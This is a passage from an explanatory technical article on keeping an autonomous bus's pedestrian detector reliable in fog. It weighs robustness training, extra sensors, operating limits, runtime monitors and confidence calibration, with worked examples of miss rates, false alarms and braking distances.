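Some methods of improving robustness make a model less accurate on clean images. In the AugMix comparison, training on deliberate attacks raised the average clean error of four CIFAR-10 networks from 5.4% to 17.3%. Adding repainted photographs to the ordinary ImageNet training set raised ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 27.2%. Yang and colleagues' method lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. They describe the trade-off as consistent, although another of their networks, VGG19, improved from 73.9% to 75.9%.

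AugMix is evidence that a network can become more robust without losing accuracy on clean images. It lowered ResNet-50's clean error from 23.9% to 22.4% while making the network more robust. Hendrycks and colleagues trained that network for longer than the standard schedule, which may explain part of the gain. Mintun and colleagues write that improving corruption robustness often slightly improves clean accuracy. The effect on clean accuracy therefore depends on the training method, and a team has to measure it for its own detector.

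Even a small cost can matter when bad weather is rare. Suppose retraining cuts the bus's miss rate in fog from 10% to 2% but raises it in clear air from 0.5% to 0.7%. If 1% of encounters happen in fog, the expected number of misses in 10,000 encounters is:

before: 9,900 × 0.5% + 100 × 10% = 59.5

after: 9,900 × 0.7% + 100 × 2% = 71.3

The retrained detector is much better in fog but misses more people overall. The engineers could keep both and use the new one only in fog, but then the bus would need a reliable way to recognise fog.

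### Adding radar or lidar

A second sensor can supply information that the camera image lacks. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog with little loss because the droplets are far smaller than the waves. Lidar provides its own light, so it works in the dark.

Radar and lidar have weaknesses too. Radar gives a coarse picture, and a person standing still is hard to distinguish from a post or a parked car. Lidar light scatters in fog much as visible light does, and it has to travel to the object and back. If fog weakens lidar and visible light equally, a pedestrian 50 metres away at a visibility of 150 metres returns only about 14% as much light as in clear air (exp(−2 × 0.02 × 50)).

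A simple laser reading also can't replace the camera's ability to recognise objects. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency brake that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser signal alone doesn't distinguish the two, so the car would have to stop for everything.

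Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee that the system will use it well when the camera fails. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, fell from 70.9 to 52.2 when the camera images were corrupted, even though its lidar data were intact. Camera-only BEVFormer lost about the same number of points, falling from 51.8 to 33.8. BEVFusion therefore did about as well with corrupted images as BEVFormer did with clean ones, but the two systems also differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of lidar.

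Those tests also leave out weather that affects several sensors at once, such as heavy rain. Wet snow can stick to the front of a bus and cover the camera, lidar window and radar housing, so the engineers have to test all the sensors together in such weather.

An extra sensor helps the bus most if the main problem is fog or darkness, which radar can largely handle. If the main problem is snow building up on the front, a heated lens or wiper may help more.

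### Narrowing the ODD

If the detector meets its requirement at a visibility of 200 metres but not at 150, the operator could raise the minimum operating visibility to 200 metres. If visibility is between 150 and 200 metres for 0.3% of the operating time, the operator would lose about 30 minutes of service in every 10,000. That may be much cheaper than a new sensor, and the operator can do it immediately.

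Narrowing the ODD works best for conditions that the operator can check before departure, such as darkness or a forecast of heavy snow. Fog patches are harder to check for, because there may be fog at the river when the depot is clear. The operator could put visibility meters along the route, but a meter can miss a fog bank between two stations.

Someone or something must also enforce the limit. The Tesla investigation shows the danger of leaving enforcement to drivers, and the bus has no driver, so it needs a runtime monitor.

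### Four kinds of runtime monitor

**Image-quality checks** measure properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness before the detector sees the image. On a fixed route, the bus could measure the contrast of landmarks. If a sign 60 metres away keeps only 30% of its usual contrast, then b = ln(1/0.3)/60 ≈ 0.02, which means a visibility of about 150 metres. A second, nearer sign helps distinguish fog from a dirty lens, because fog lowers the contrast of the distant sign more, while a thin, even film of dirt affects both about equally.

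These checks can fail when conditions combine. For example, noise adds fine detail to an image, so a blurred, noisy image may score as sharp on a simple measure of sharpness.

**Out-of-distribution detection** flags images unlike the training data. A common method compares the network's internal features for a new image with those for the training images and raises an alarm if they are too far apart. Ferreira and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images can be the wrong target, because unfamiliarity isn't a reliable sign of danger. An unusual advertisement on a bus shelter might trigger an alarm even though the detector finds everyone on the pavement. The detector might also miss a person in a dark coat on a familiar street at dusk, with no alarm. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how well it catches wrong outputs.

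**Disagreement between models** is a warning sign, such as when one detector reports a pedestrian and another doesn't. This helps only when the models make different mistakes, and the five detectors facing the partly hidden stop sign did not. In fog, comparing the camera with radar is more useful because radar is less likely to miss the same person.

**Consistency checks** run the detector again on a slightly changed copy of the frame, such as a darker one. If a bounding box disappears, the detection was fragile. Like any measure of stability, this check cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every version of the frame. Running the detector on three extra copies per frame also quadruples its computing load.

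### Can the detector's own confidence serve as the monitor?

Using confidence as the monitor would add almost no computation, since the detector already produces it, but confidence becomes less reliable in the conditions where the bus would need it most. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty when the test images differ from the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues summarise its finding as a substantial deterioration in calibration. In their own experiments, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, grew from 5.7 percentage points on clean images to 23.0 on corrupted ones. With AugMix, it grew from 3.6 to 8.5.

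*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also reports that calibration error on a set of corrupted small images rose steadily with the severity of the corruption for every method tested. Standard corrections helped in many cases but did much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

One such correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. This can reduce overconfidence, but as *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out, it can't create a missing signal. If a model gives identical scores to a correct answer and a wrong one, the scores will still be identical after scaling.

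*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review, describes how some detectors give high confidence scores to wrong boxes in new conditions, while others give low scores to correct ones. It adds that these scores are difficult to correct without labelled images from those conditions.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence. They trained five detectors on clear days and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Confidence matched accuracy best in the YOLO detectors, so the choice of detector matters. But calibration is measured only on the boxes that a detector reports. If a detector misses a pedestrian completely, it produces no box or confidence score for them, so even a well-calibrated detector can fail to give a warning.

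Another option is to lower the confidence threshold in bad weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested this with the detector YOLOv8x, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects on average. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand met the target in each condition, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects, and thresholds low enough to meet the target produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

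To switch thresholds, the vehicle must also identify the weather. The camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

### Most warnings of a rare condition are false

Suppose the bus drives for 10,000 minutes, 1% of them in fog. Its monitor detects 95% of foggy minutes and gives a false alarm in 5% of clear ones:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes of fog | 95 | 5 |
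| 9,900 clear minutes | 495 | 9,405 |

The bus receives 590 minutes of warnings, and only 95 of them, or 16%, are real. It would spend more than eight hours driving slowly in clear air, even with a 95% detection rate. Operators would be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor would then miss more fog.

The share of warnings that are real depends on how common fog is. On autumn mornings with fog 20% of the time, the same monitor would give 190 true and 40 false minutes of warning in every 1,000, so 83% of the warning time would be real. The bus could therefore weight each warning according to the date, time and local forecast.

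A warning that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Taylor and colleagues use a rule for single detections that also works here. Let λ be the number of false alarms that the operator would accept to avoid one miss. If the probability of fog is p, ignoring the warning has an expected cost of λp and acting on it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting is better when:

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With p = 16%, the bus should act if λ is above about 5.2. Slowing down does little harm compared with driving blind, so λ for that response might be 50, and a 2% chance of fog would be enough to justify it. Stopping in the road is more disruptive and could cause a rear-end collision, so it needs stronger evidence. The bus can therefore slow down at the first warning and pull in at the next stop if a second check confirms the fog.

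Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms. If their errors were independent, about 90 minutes of true alarms and 25 minutes of false ones would remain. But steam or a white lorry close ahead might set off both monitors, and the bus would miss ten minutes of fog instead of five.

### Testing the monitor

A monitor can fail in bad conditions too, so it needs its own robustness test. The test should include fog combined with noise, dirt and darkness, and clear scenes that look like fog. It should also count how often the monitor gives no warning when the detector misses someone, because a monitor that catches 95% of foggy minutes may still miss the few in which the detector fails.

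The warning must also come early enough for the bus to slow down. Suppose the bus is travelling at 40 km/h and has to be down to 25 km/h before visibility falls to 75 metres. If the monitor takes three seconds to detect the fog, the bus covers 33 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers, takes another 38 metres, so the bus travels 71 metres in all before it reaches 25 km/h.

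If visibility falls from 150 to 75 metres over only 50 metres of road, the warning comes too late, and the bus is still travelling at about 34 km/h when it enters the thick fog. At that speed it needs 37 metres to stop on a wet road, and a pedestrian 37 metres away keeps only about 22% of their contrast, compared with 38% at the stopping distance for 25 km/h.

The engineers could have the monitor warn at a visibility of 200 metres instead, which would give the bus more time but also cause more false alarms. To find out whether this gives the bus enough time, they should record the visibility, the bus's speed and the delay each time it enters fog, and count each fog bank as one trial. Showing that the bus slows down in time for at least 95% of fog banks would take 59 fog banks with no late warnings. If the monitor uses the detector's internal features, the engineers have to repeat this test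 whenever they retrain the detector.
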